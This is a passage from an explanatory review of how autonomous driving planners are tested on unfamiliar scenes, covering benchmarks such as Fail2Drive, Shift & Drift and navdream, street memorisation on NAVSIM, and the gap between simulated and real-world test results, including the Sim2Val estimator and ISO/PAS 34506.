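| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 (privileged) | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |
| Rule-based expert (privileged) | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8 |

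The average success rate falls from 63% to 48%, and the seven relative drops average 22.8%. PlanT 2.0 has the highest score of the seven on familiar scenes and the largest drop, even though it receives exact object positions. As on CARNOVEL's roundabouts, a planner with accurate perception still did worse in unfamiliar scenes.

Gerstenecker and colleagues score individual scenario types by the harmonic mean of the Driving Score and the success rate. This mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a planner with 80 on one and 20 on the other gets 32. They focus on the four planners that drive well on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0.

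The average drop for these four was 53.6% on scenarios that need unfamiliar behaviour, 33.6% on those where the car has to steer around something new, and only 7.2% on those where it has to slow down or stop for an unfamiliar object or sign. Planners that detect objects were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, perhaps because an animal with long, upright legs looks more like a pedestrian.

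Blocked roads caused some of the worst failures. Lorries, vans or hay bales close the whole road, and the car should stop and wait until the simulator removes them after 60 seconds. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5% and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. In one run, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed.

When a wall stood across the road, all four planners' scores fell from about 100 to 0. Four of the five walls carry a life-size picture of a road, and SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in one of them. The pictures can't fully explain the failures, because the planners also failed at the fifth wall, which has no road on it, and TransFuser++ has a laser scanner that measures distance regardless of what is printed on a surface.

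TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 seem to have learned the typical layout of CARLA's roadworks instead of checking whether the lane ahead was clear. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when the team removed the main warning sign but left the obstruction. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left the sign. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox that wasn't in its way, probably because it stood where CARLA usually places a cone.

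The rule-based expert succeeds on 95.3% of the shifted routes, which confirms that they can be driven. This doesn't prove that they are as easy as the familiar ones for a planner with cameras, because the expert gets exact positions from the simulator and the team extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenarios.

Some pairs match more closely than others. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal changes only the object. For blocked roads, walls and pedestrians walking in the lane, the familiar route has no event at all, so the drop also reflects the difficulty of responding to any event. These pairs belong to the behaviour group, which has the largest drop. Driving into a wall is still a serious failure, but the size of that drop is a weaker measure of the effect of unfamiliarity than the animal or roadworks results.

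Planners can improve on such scenes without training on them. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a planner that learns from the situations its own driving leads to shortly before an expert takes over. Its success rate on the shifted routes was about 8 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. It also slows down and stops at fully blocked roads, which were not in its training.

### Shift & Drift: new cities and noisy controls

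Fail2Drive changes one thing at a time in an artificial town, whereas moving to a new city in the real world changes the streets, crowds and local habits all at once. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro and colleagues measured how such a move affects planners trained on nuPlan's recordings.

The drone recordings yielded 1,182 nuPlan scenes: 490 from Sindelfingen, 206 from Stuttgart, 205 from Munich, 180 from San Francisco and 101 from Berlin. The software cuts the recordings into 18-second windows, with three seconds of history and 15 seconds for the test. A drone recording has no ego vehicle, so the software picks any car that moves faster than 1 metre per second at some point and never overlaps another road user. The scenes are not fully independent of one another, because the same window can supply several ego vehicles and neighbouring windows overlap by six seconds.

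A separate part of the benchmark measures state drift by adding errors to the planner's steering and acceleration commands. In the simpler version, every step gets a new random error, unrelated to the last. The other version uses correlated noise, which lasts for several steps, as a crosswind or a misaligned wheel would. Its error x changes from one step to the next like this:

x_next = x − θ × x × Δt + σ × √Δt × ε

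Here Δt is the length of the step, σ sets the strength of the noise, and ε is a new random number at each step, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The constant θ, which is 2 per second, sets how strongly the error is pulled back towards zero. With steps of a tenth of a second, 80% of the error carries over to the next step. Without new noise, a steering-rate error of 0.1 radians per second would shrink to 0.08, then 0.064, and reach about 0.03 after half a second.

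The table shows nuPlan scores with replayed traffic. The noise columns use the strongest of three levels, on the standard Val14 scenes.

| Planner | Val14 | New cities | Val14, independent noise | Val14, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| PLUTO (imitation plus rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
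| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| Recorded human path | 96.4 | 90.7 | | |

Canevaro and colleagues report score drops of up to 76%, which is Diffusion Planner's fall from 89.9 on Val14 to 21.5 in Munich. But their results show a larger drop for PLUTO, which scored 11.9 in Sindelfingen, 87% below its Val14 score.

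CaRL was much steadier, but it wasn't safer than PDM-Closed. Both avoided at-fault collisions in 89.25% of the new scenes, so each caused a collision in about one scene in nine. CaRL's advantage came from covering 83% of the human driver's distance, compared with 50% for PDM-Closed.

The scores also depend on the traffic model. When the surrounding cars react, PLUTO's score rises to 63.0 and CaRL's falls to 70.3, so CaRL's lead over the next-best planner shrinks from 24.5 points to about seven.

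Reinforcement learning plausibly explains why CaRL is stable under noise, since CaRL practised recovering from its own errors. But CaRL is the only planner in the comparison trained this way, and its training reward closely matches the terms in nuPlan's score. Canevaro and colleagues say they haven't separated the effects of the reward, the closed-loop training and the planner's flexibility.

Correlated noise harmed planners' driving more than independent noise did, even though its errors are typically only about half as large at any one moment. The errors keep pushing the car in the same direction, and planners trained by imitation often failed to steer back. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane into oncoming traffic.

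The paper's results don't support its further conclusion that noise is especially harmful in unfamiliar cities. The strongest correlated noise lowered Diffusion Planner's score by 37 points on Val14 and by 7 in the new cities. All five planners lost less in the new cities, both in points and as a percentage, probably because they were already failing many of those scenes and had fewer points to lose.

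### What the looser thresholds change

Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several of nuPlan's limits for the new cities.

| Limit | nuPlan | New cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance outside the drivable area | 0.3 metres | 3 metres |
| Distance against oncoming traffic before a score of 0 | 6 metres | 10 metres |
| Minimum time to collision | 1 second | 0.5 seconds |
| Hardest comfortable braking | 4.05 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

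Changing the limits was justified because under the original ones, the recorded human drivers scored about 65 instead of 90, mostly for manoeuvres that were safe. People on narrow, crowded streets pass closer to each other and sometimes leave their lane to let someone through.

However, some of the new limits are very loose. A three-metre margin is wider than a car, so a planner could drive entirely off the road without a penalty. Half a second leaves a gap of only five metres to a stationary object at 10 metres per second. Choosing the limits so that the human drivers pass also makes the human score of 90.7 less informative.

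Looser limits can only raise a score, so the planners' scores would have dropped from Val14 by at least as much under the original limits. The gap between a planner and the recorded human path in the same scenes is still a better measure than the drop, because the same limits apply to both. PDM-Closed scored 3.6 points below the human path on Val14 and 42.6 below it in the new cities. For CaRL, the gap grew from 2.5 to 18.1 points. Some of the growth in these gaps may come from harder streets, and replayed traffic favours the human path.

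### navdream: the same street in snow

None of the planners in Shift & Drift uses cameras, so that benchmark can't measure how unfamiliar weather or lighting affects a planner's perception. New rainy recordings from different streets wouldn't isolate this effect either. *The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same streets and changes only the images.

The navdream benchmark uses the image generator Flux to redraw each of 2,304 NAVSIM test scenes in ten styles, including heavy snow, heavy rain, sunset, motion blur and the look of the CARLA simulator. Flux keeps the road, vehicles and other objects in place as far as possible. The benchmark scores each plan with NAVSIM's extended PDM Score.

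The team trained each planner in three ways. The ordinary version trained only on the original images. The second version also trained on five of the altered styles. The third replaced the planner's vision network with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, and left that model unchanged while training the rest. The results below for altered images come from the other five styles, which no planner was trained on.

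| Planner | Score, original images | Score, altered images | Drop | Drop after training on other styles | Drop with unchanged DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent TransFuser | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

Leaving the vision model unchanged seems to matter. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues with a smaller DINOv3, the drop was 7.5% when they fine-tuned the model on driving data and 2.2% when they left it unchanged.

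A planner whose score drops by 1% when scenes are redrawn with snow may still be unable to drive in real snow. Real snow also lengthens braking distances and changes how other people drive, and navdream excludes these effects by design. The drop also has to be read together with the score itself, because a planner that ignored its cameras would show no drop.

### Driving from memory on NAVSIM

navdream's pictures are unfamiliar, but most of its streets are not. In NAVSIM, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene, according to Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. A planner could therefore remember a street instead of reading it from the images.

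In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested how well a planner can drive using stored knowledge of a place. They replaced the camera images in DrivoR, one of the leading NAVSIM planners, with stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres. These features contain the shape of the road and perhaps how busy it usually is, but nothing about who is there now.

| What the planner receives besides the car's motion and command | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive success (%) |
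|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 93.7 | 30.5 |
| Stored features from earlier drives | 91.1 | 9.5 |
| Nothing else | 72.9 | 2.4 |

On NAVSIM, the planner with stored features scores less than three points below the one with current sensor data. It drives more cautiously, which helps it avoid collisions over four seconds. Data about the car's own motion also helps, as it did for Ego-MLP on nuScenes. A high NAVSIM score therefore doesn't prove that a planner used information about the current traffic. On Bench2Drive, where the car starts from rest and has to respond to other road users over much longer drives, the planner with stored features completed only 21 of 220 routes without an infraction.

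This planner received its memories during the test. Evidence conflicts on the separate question of whether ordinary planners memorise streets during training. Löwens and colleagues retrained the camera version of DrivoR without Pittsburgh and tested it there on NAVSIM version 2. Its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. They also found no drop in CARLA after withholding two towns, and concluded that memorising places is unlikely to be the main reason for high scores.

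Poh and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a larger test. They split the NAVSIM recordings again so that training and test scenes came from separate streets, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. They then trained one version of each planner on the original split and another on the new one, and compared the two on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on.

| Planner | Trained on the original division | Trained on separate streets | Difference |
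|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 |

Ego-MLP can't recognise places, so its loss of 1.5 points roughly shows how much the other differences between the training sets matter. The remaining planners lost two to three times as much or more. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction, but only 0.7 elsewhere. Some planners trained on the original division also drew roads that no camera could see. Together, these results are strong evidence that the planners remember places.

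The Pittsburgh result doesn't directly contradict this. Löwens and colleagues' test includes reconstructed images away from the recorded path, where memorizing a street may help less. When Poh and colleagues withheld Pittsburgh from training and tested on ordinary recordings, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. They didn't repeat that experiment with DrivoR, although it lost 3.4 points in the main comparison.

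The four planners ranked in the same order on separate streets. But differences in how well planners memorize places could easily exceed the gaps between the leading NAVSIM scores.

### What each design isolates

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Other possible reasons for a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARNOVEL | Road shape | Simulator and sensors | Harder manoeuvres |
| interPlan | Obstacles, destinations and other road users' behaviour | Streets and simulator | Tasks that need skills the planner never had |
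| Fail2Drive | One object or event | Route and traffic setup | No event on some familiar routes |
| Shift & Drift, new cities | Streets, crowds, local habits and scoring limits | Simulator and type of input | Denser traffic |
| Shift & Drift, noise | Execution of the planner's commands | Scenes and scoring | A car that is harder to control |
| navdream | Appearance of the images | Layout and traffic | Errors in the redrawn images |
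| NAVSIM on separate streets | Places in the training data | Test scenes and planner design | A different mix of cities in training |

Poh and colleagues have the cleanest test of familiarity, because they compare two versions of a planner on the same scenes and change only the training data. Withheld-data tests of forecasting have to use a simple forecaster to estimate how hard the new scenes are, but this test doesn't. It can't cover events that nobody recorded, so it can't replace Fail2Drive's tests with blocked roads.

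The most useful test for a developer depends on the planned change. Shift & Drift most closely resembles a launch in a new city, while navdream suits a developer worried about cameras in bad weather. Fail2Drive is better for finding the cause of a failure, because an engineer can restore the cones one by one and see when the planner responds again.

### After developers have seen the test

A public benchmark gradually becomes familiar even if nobody trains on its scenes, because developers study the failures and keep the planner changes that raise the score. Later papers also compare their results with earlier ones on the same scenes, as *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) did with CARNOVEL.

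Fail2Drive's rules forbid training or fine-tuning on its routes, scenario definitions and new objects, but they don't rule out tuning by hand. Huang and colleagues revised ROSE-Drive's driving skills using records of its Fail2Drive runs, without retraining any network. Its final score comes from scenes its developers had studied, so its runs before those revisions are better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar scenes.

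The check is to freeze the planner, generate fresh scenes by the same recipe and compare the two scores. The second set of Bench2Drive routes, with the same types of event, makes this possible. Huang and colleagues list these success rates for three planners without ROSE-Drive:

| Planner | Original routes (%) | New routes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 75.5 | 66.4 |
| SimLingo | 67.3 | 70.5 |
| TransFuser++ | 67.3 | 70.0 |

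AutoMoT lost nine points while the other two gained about three, so the new routes don't seem to be harder in general, and AutoMoT may have been better suited to the old ones. The evidence is weak. With 220 routes in each set, chance alone can produce a difference of almost nine points, and different groups ran some of the tests.

Testers can't tell whether developers have tuned a planner to particular types of scenario by running it on new routes of the same types. They need to keep whole types private. The Longest6 routes, which Huang and colleagues kept out of development, serve a similar purpose. AutoMoT's score on those routes rose from 44 to 52 after the revisions made during the work on Fail2Drive, so at least some of the revisions helped on other routes. However, Longest6 tests longer drives rather than stranger events.

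Tools for making new scenes already exist. Fail2Drive includes software for building scenarios and an expert that can check whether each one is solvable. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) used interPlan's editing tools to create a new set, InterPlan-LongTail.

New scenes may also be harder, so the comparison needs a reference planner that was finished before the benchmark appeared. Suppose a recent planner falls from 90% success on the public scenes to 70% on new, private ones, while the reference planner falls from 60% to 58%. Greater difficulty would then explain about two points of the recent planner's fall, and the other 18 would be a sign that its developers had tuned it to the public scenes.

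## Do simulated results hold for real cars?

A planner that handles new scenes in a simulator may still fail in them on a real road. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what would happen in the same test on a real road. Every simulator has one, because its roads, sensors, traffic and cars are approximations. Developers need to know how often the gap changes the result of a test.

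The gap between simulation and real driving can produce two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the planner fails in simulation but would pass in a real car, so engineers waste time on faults that the real car doesn't have. When the planner passes in simulation but would fail in a real car, the result is false confidence, which is more dangerous because nobody looks for a fault that the tests didn't show.

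### When a small error changes the result

Suppose a child steps into the road in front of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, and the planner brakes immediately. A simulated car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 14.1 metres. If the real tyres allow only 7 metres per second squared, the real car needs 16.1 metres. If the child is 15 metres away, the planner passes the simulated test, but the real car hits the child. If the child is 30 metres away, both cars stop in time, so the simulator's braking error doesn't change the result.

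Each part of a simulator can be wrong in either direction.

| Part of the simulation | How it can hide a real failure | How it can invent a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The images lack the low sun that would blind a real camera | A planner trained on real images misses a van because the simulated one looks strange |
| Road users | Simulated drivers always brake to let the car merge | A replayed car drives into the ego vehicle because it can't brake |
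| Vehicle dynamics | The tyres grip a wet road too well | The car responds too slowly to steering and clips a van |
| Timing | The simulator pauses while the planner computes | An overloaded test computer delays the planner's commands |

These errors can also cancel each other out. If the simulated car brakes better than the real one but receives its commands too late, it may still stop in the right place. Correcting only the delay would then make the result less accurate.

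Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are among the things that are costly or difficult to simulate well. They also said that how realistic a simulator needs to be depends on its purpose. For example, poor reflections don't affect a test of a privileged planner.

### What 235 studies measured

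For their October 2026 survey of research on the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched Scopus, a scientific literature database, and found 4,195 English-language papers published since 2018. They removed 1,009 because they couldn't verify that the publishers used peer review, 2,899 because they were off topic, and 52 because they were themselves surveys. Of the remaining 235 studies, 179 tried to reduce the gap and 56 only measured it.

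The team sorted the measurements into four main types: sensor data or perception (107 studies), driving behaviour such as speed and path (96), vehicle dynamics (37), and safety outcomes such as collisions (34). Only 61 studies used more than one type, and only three used all four.

A single family of measures rarely shows whether the gap between simulation and reality changes a test result. A team might find that simulated laser scans contain too few points. It must also measure the driving to learn whether the planner brakes later as a result, and measure the outcome to learn whether the car then hits anything. Even using several families doesn't prove that the gap changed the result, and Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many of the 61 studies established such a link.

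They give no reason for the low number, but the scope of the studies probably explains much of it. Of the 235 studies, 193 deal with one aspect of the gap, and 89 don't test any driving software. Researchers who check a rain model for a laser scanner, for example, have no driving to measure.

### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Researchers have to run the same test in simulation and on a real car to find out how often the results agree. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a full-size Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In their test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The team built a detailed virtual copy of a test track in California and simulated 1,294 versions of the scene, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far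 they walked before hesitating, and how long they stopped.

A run counted as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. That happened in about 2% of the simulated cases. The team then chose two unsafe and five safe cases and repeated them on the track with a pedestrian dummy, in 23 runs.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
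| Unsafe (2 cases) | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe (5 cases) | 1 run | 14 runs |

The track result matched the simulated one in 62.5% of the runs of unsafe cases and 93.3% of the runs of safe ones. These rates are very uncertain. Even if all 23 runs were independent, 1 unsafe run among the 15 runs of safe cases would be compatible with a true rate of unsafe runs from below 1% to about 32% in such cases.

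The simulation did help the team find a real weakness in Apollo. In one of the five confirmed unsafe runs, the car hit the pedestrian dummy after Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second. In four of the six unsafe track runs, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the dummy and going first.

The only case of false confidence was a near miss, in which the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on one track run. The team had picked this case because it was close to the unsafe ones, so the same error would probably be less common in a random sample of safe cases.

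Even a low rate of false confidence can hide many failures, because most simulated cases are safe. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are unsafe in simulation, and 62.5% of those are also unsafe on the track. That makes about 12 real failures. If just 1% of the 980 cases that are safe in simulation are unsafe on the track, they add about 10 more, so the simulation has missed nearly half of all the failures.

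Some of the mismatches came from the real-world tests. A person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and in one case the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. The team also lists errors in the car's starting position, differences in how the car and the dummy moved, sparser simulated laser scans, and the different computers that ran Apollo.

To separate some of these causes, Fremont and colleagues simulated several track runs again, five times each, using the pedestrian's actual timing from each run. On a measure that combines space and time, the real path was roughly 3.5 to 6.5 times further from the simulated paths than they were from each other, so chance variation in the software doesn't explain the whole gap. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly represent a slight uphill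 slope.

### A small car that failed in the wrong scenes

A simulator can have a similar overall failure rate to reality without reproducing the same failures. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared a small car driving around indoor tracks with its digital twin, a virtual copy of the car and its surroundings. They tested an end-to-end system that steers from camera images and a modular system that detects obstacles by measuring distance. A run failed if the car left the lane or hit an obstacle.

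The team also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while software adds virtual obstacles to its sensor data.

| System and scene | Real failures | Simulated failures | Mixed-reality failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
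| Modular, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The real car failed 7 of 29 runs (24%) and the simulated car failed 5 of 29 (17%), but they failed in different scenes. All the real failures came in two scenes that the simulated car always completed, and all the simulated failures came in a third scene that the real car always completed. Comparing only the totals could therefore make the simulator seem more accurate than it was.

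Simulation gave false confidence in the modular system because the simulated distance data were too clean to cause the real perception errors. When the team gave the planner exact obstacle positions, the car completed all eight runs of the hard scene, both on the real track and in simulation. The average difference between the real and simulated paths also fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

The simulated car's movement was also inaccurate. It travelled 30% too far in the throttle tests, and its left turns had a radius of about 1 metre instead of 1.8. These errors affected the outcome less than the perception errors did. They could matter more for a two-tonne car at motorway speed, where tyre grip and braking distance are much more important.

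Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every row, though each row had only three to eight runs. It needs a real car and enough space, so it can't replace millions of simulated runs, but it could help developers check the simulated results that matter most. An earlier paper, *Mind the Gap!* (2021), compared a small car with a faithful digital twin and also found important differences between them. It concluded, however, that the driving network's uncertainty in simulation can help predict some real outcomes.

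### When simulators disagree

Running the same test in a second simulator is cheaper than using a track. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two simulators used by the car industry, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite it among the studies in which the choice of simulator changed the results. When two simulators give different results, at least one must be wrong about the real car, so testers have a reason to try that scene on a track.

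*Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined the results of two general-purpose simulators and gave priority to failures that appeared in both. This predicted failures better than either simulator alone, but the paper checked the predictions against a digital twin of a small car, which is a third simulation. Two simulators can also agree because they leave out the same thing. If neither includes low sun, both will miss a failure caused by glare.

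Physical tests need checking too. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from a German test facility where artificial rain set to 50 millimetres an hour averaged only about 31. If a planner passes both there and in a simulator set to 31 millimetres an hour, the results agree, but they are little evidence that it can handle 50.

### Correcting a simulated average with paired runs

Developers can use an imperfect simulator if they know how its results relate to real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine a small number of real drives with a large number of simulated ones. Each real drive has a simulated version of the same scene, and the two results form a pair. The method uses a control variate, a second quantity that is cheap to measure and rises and falls with the one of interest. The estimate of the real average is:

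estimate = R − β × (S_pairs − S_extra)

R is the average real result in the pairs, S_pairs is the average simulated result in the same pairs, and S_extra is the average over the additional simulated runs. The factor β sets the size of the correction. With n pairs and k extra runs, its best value is:

β = k / (k + n) × covariance of real and simulated results / variance of simulated results

Suppose we want to estimate how much room a car leaves when it passes stopped vehicles. In 100 paired runs, the average clearance is 1.50 metres on the road and 1.70 metres in simulation. Over a very large number of extra simulated runs, the average is 1.60 metres, so the paired scenes seem slightly easier than usual. If β is 0.8, the corrected estimate is 1.50 − 0.8 × (1.70 − 1.60), or 1.42 metres.

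The simulator overstates the clearance by 20 centimetres in the pairs, but this constant error cancels out because the formula uses only the difference between two simulated averages. The method needs simulated results that rise and fall with the real ones, even if the simulated results are always too high.

The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. If V is the variance of the real results from run to run, then:

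variance of the estimate = (V / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

Suppose the real clearances have a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, so V is 0.36. With 100 real runs alone, the average has a variance of 0.0036 and a standard error of 6 centimetres. If ρ² is 0.5, adding a practically unlimited number of simulated runs halves the variance to 0.0018 and reduces the standard error to 4.2 centimetres. Without simulation, the developer would need 200 real runs for the same precision. With 900 extra simulated runs, the variance falls by 45% instead of 50%.

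The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, tested the method on real drives, using an internal simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes. They had 138 pairs of real and simulated runs at intersections, plus 781 extra simulated runs, and 75 pairs on curvy roads, plus 423 extra simulated runs. The variance of the estimates fell by 69.5% to 82.9% for the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the lane's centre. In the best case, the developer would have needed 807 real runs to match the precision of the 138 pairs.

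Both measures had correlations above 0.9, which is unusually favourable. The simulator started from recordings of the same drives and ran the same driving software, and neither measure involves a rare event. In another experiment, with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the basic method reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a small network on some of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commands. This raised the correlation to about 0.6, but the variance fell by only 6%, partly because the pairs used for training could not also be used in the estimate.

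### Why the pairs must cover the claim

The formula assumes that the paired and extra runs come from the same mix of conditions as the driving in the claim. Suppose a developer makes a claim about driving that is 90% on dry roads and 10% on snow. The real car fails 1% of its runs on dry roads and 11% on snow, so its true failure rate is 2%. The simulator treats snow as if it were dry road, so it gives a failure rate of 1% on both.

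If all the pairs come from dry roads, then R, S_pairs and S_extra will all be about 1%, so the estimate will be about 1%, half the true rate, whatever the value of β. If a tenth of the pairs come from snow, R and the estimate will both be 2% on average, which is the true rate.

Rare failures cause a similar problem even when developers choose the pairs properly. If a planner fails once in 10,000 runs, 138 pairs have a 1.4% chance of including a failure. If they include none, every real result is the same, so the calculated covariance and β are zero. The method then estimates a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty, however many failures the extra simulated runs contain.

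Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method estimates averages and doesn't capture the worst cases. Developers could add importance sampling to include more dangerous scenes, but they would still need real results from those scenes.

### What ISO/PAS 34506 qualifies

Under the UN rules, authorities judge simulators, but until recently they had no agreed international method for doing so. ISO (2026), the international standards organisation, published one, ISO/PAS 34506, on 7 October. It covers virtual test environments for open-loop and closed-loop tests of automated driving.

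According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme has three levels: how the simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. For a test with a stopped van, an assessor might compare simulated braking distances with track measurements, check how the developer tests each new version of the simulator, and make sure that testers don't base claims about ice on a simulator checked only on dry roads. The specification can support an application for approval under the UN rules but doesn't replace their requirements.

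The three levels make sense because even an accurate simulator can give misleading results if testers use it in conditions where nobody has checked it. But the ISO specification doesn't cover how to assess individual models, such as those for a sensor or the car's movement, and it doesn't evaluate the driving system itself. A good result in a qualified simulator therefore doesn't by itself show that a planner is safe.

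Qualification also can't show that a simulator is accurate for rare scenes that have no real comparison. An assessor can check braking on a wet track and the detection of a pedestrian dummy, but these checks don't establish what a real camera would record if a mattress fell from a lorry in heavy spray, or how nearby drivers would swerve. The developer has to argue that the checked scenes are similar enough to the rare one, and that argument gets weaker the stranger the rare scene is.

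Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, checks simulation models against physical tests, but Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that its procedure allows idealised perception. A good result therefore doesn't show that a car's cameras would detect an obstacle.

### The results developers would have to publish

Developers could settle much of this question by publishing paired results. They would run the same software version through each scene in the simulator and in a full-size car, using the same definition of failure. They would then report how many scenes the software passed in both, failed in both, or passed in only one, and explain how they chose the scenes. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for a benchmark of this kind that separates routine scenes from those near the boundary between passing and failing.

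Running each scene several times, both in the simulator and with a real car, would show how much the results vary by chance. The published data should include the measured starting positions, speeds, timings, sensor recordings and computing delays, so that others can trace the cause of a mismatch between simulated and real results. Developers would have to keep these scenes out of the data they use to adjust the simulator.

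Little of this data is public. Only seven of the 235 studies in the survey reported releasing a dataset. The survey left out industry reports that weren't peer reviewed, and companies may have far better comparisons that they haven't published.

A useful track study is practical for common types of scene. If a planner passes 300 independent scenes in simulation and then passes all of them on the track, testers can say with 95% confidence that it would fail on the track in fewer than 1% of the scenes of that kind that it passes in simulation. Fremont's team managed about 25 runs in half a day, so 300 would take 12 half-days, plus the time to set up each scene. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 runs, or 1,200 half-days.

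For rarer failures, developers would have to use events from public roads. They could simulate every crash and near miss from a few seconds before it began, using the software that was driving at the time, and do the same for a random sample of uneventful drives. They could then measure what share of real failures the simulator misses and how often it predicts failures that didn't happen. Because developers already know about the hazards they put into these simulations, they would also have to publish the list of scenes they had tested before each event, so that others could check whether the hazard was on it.
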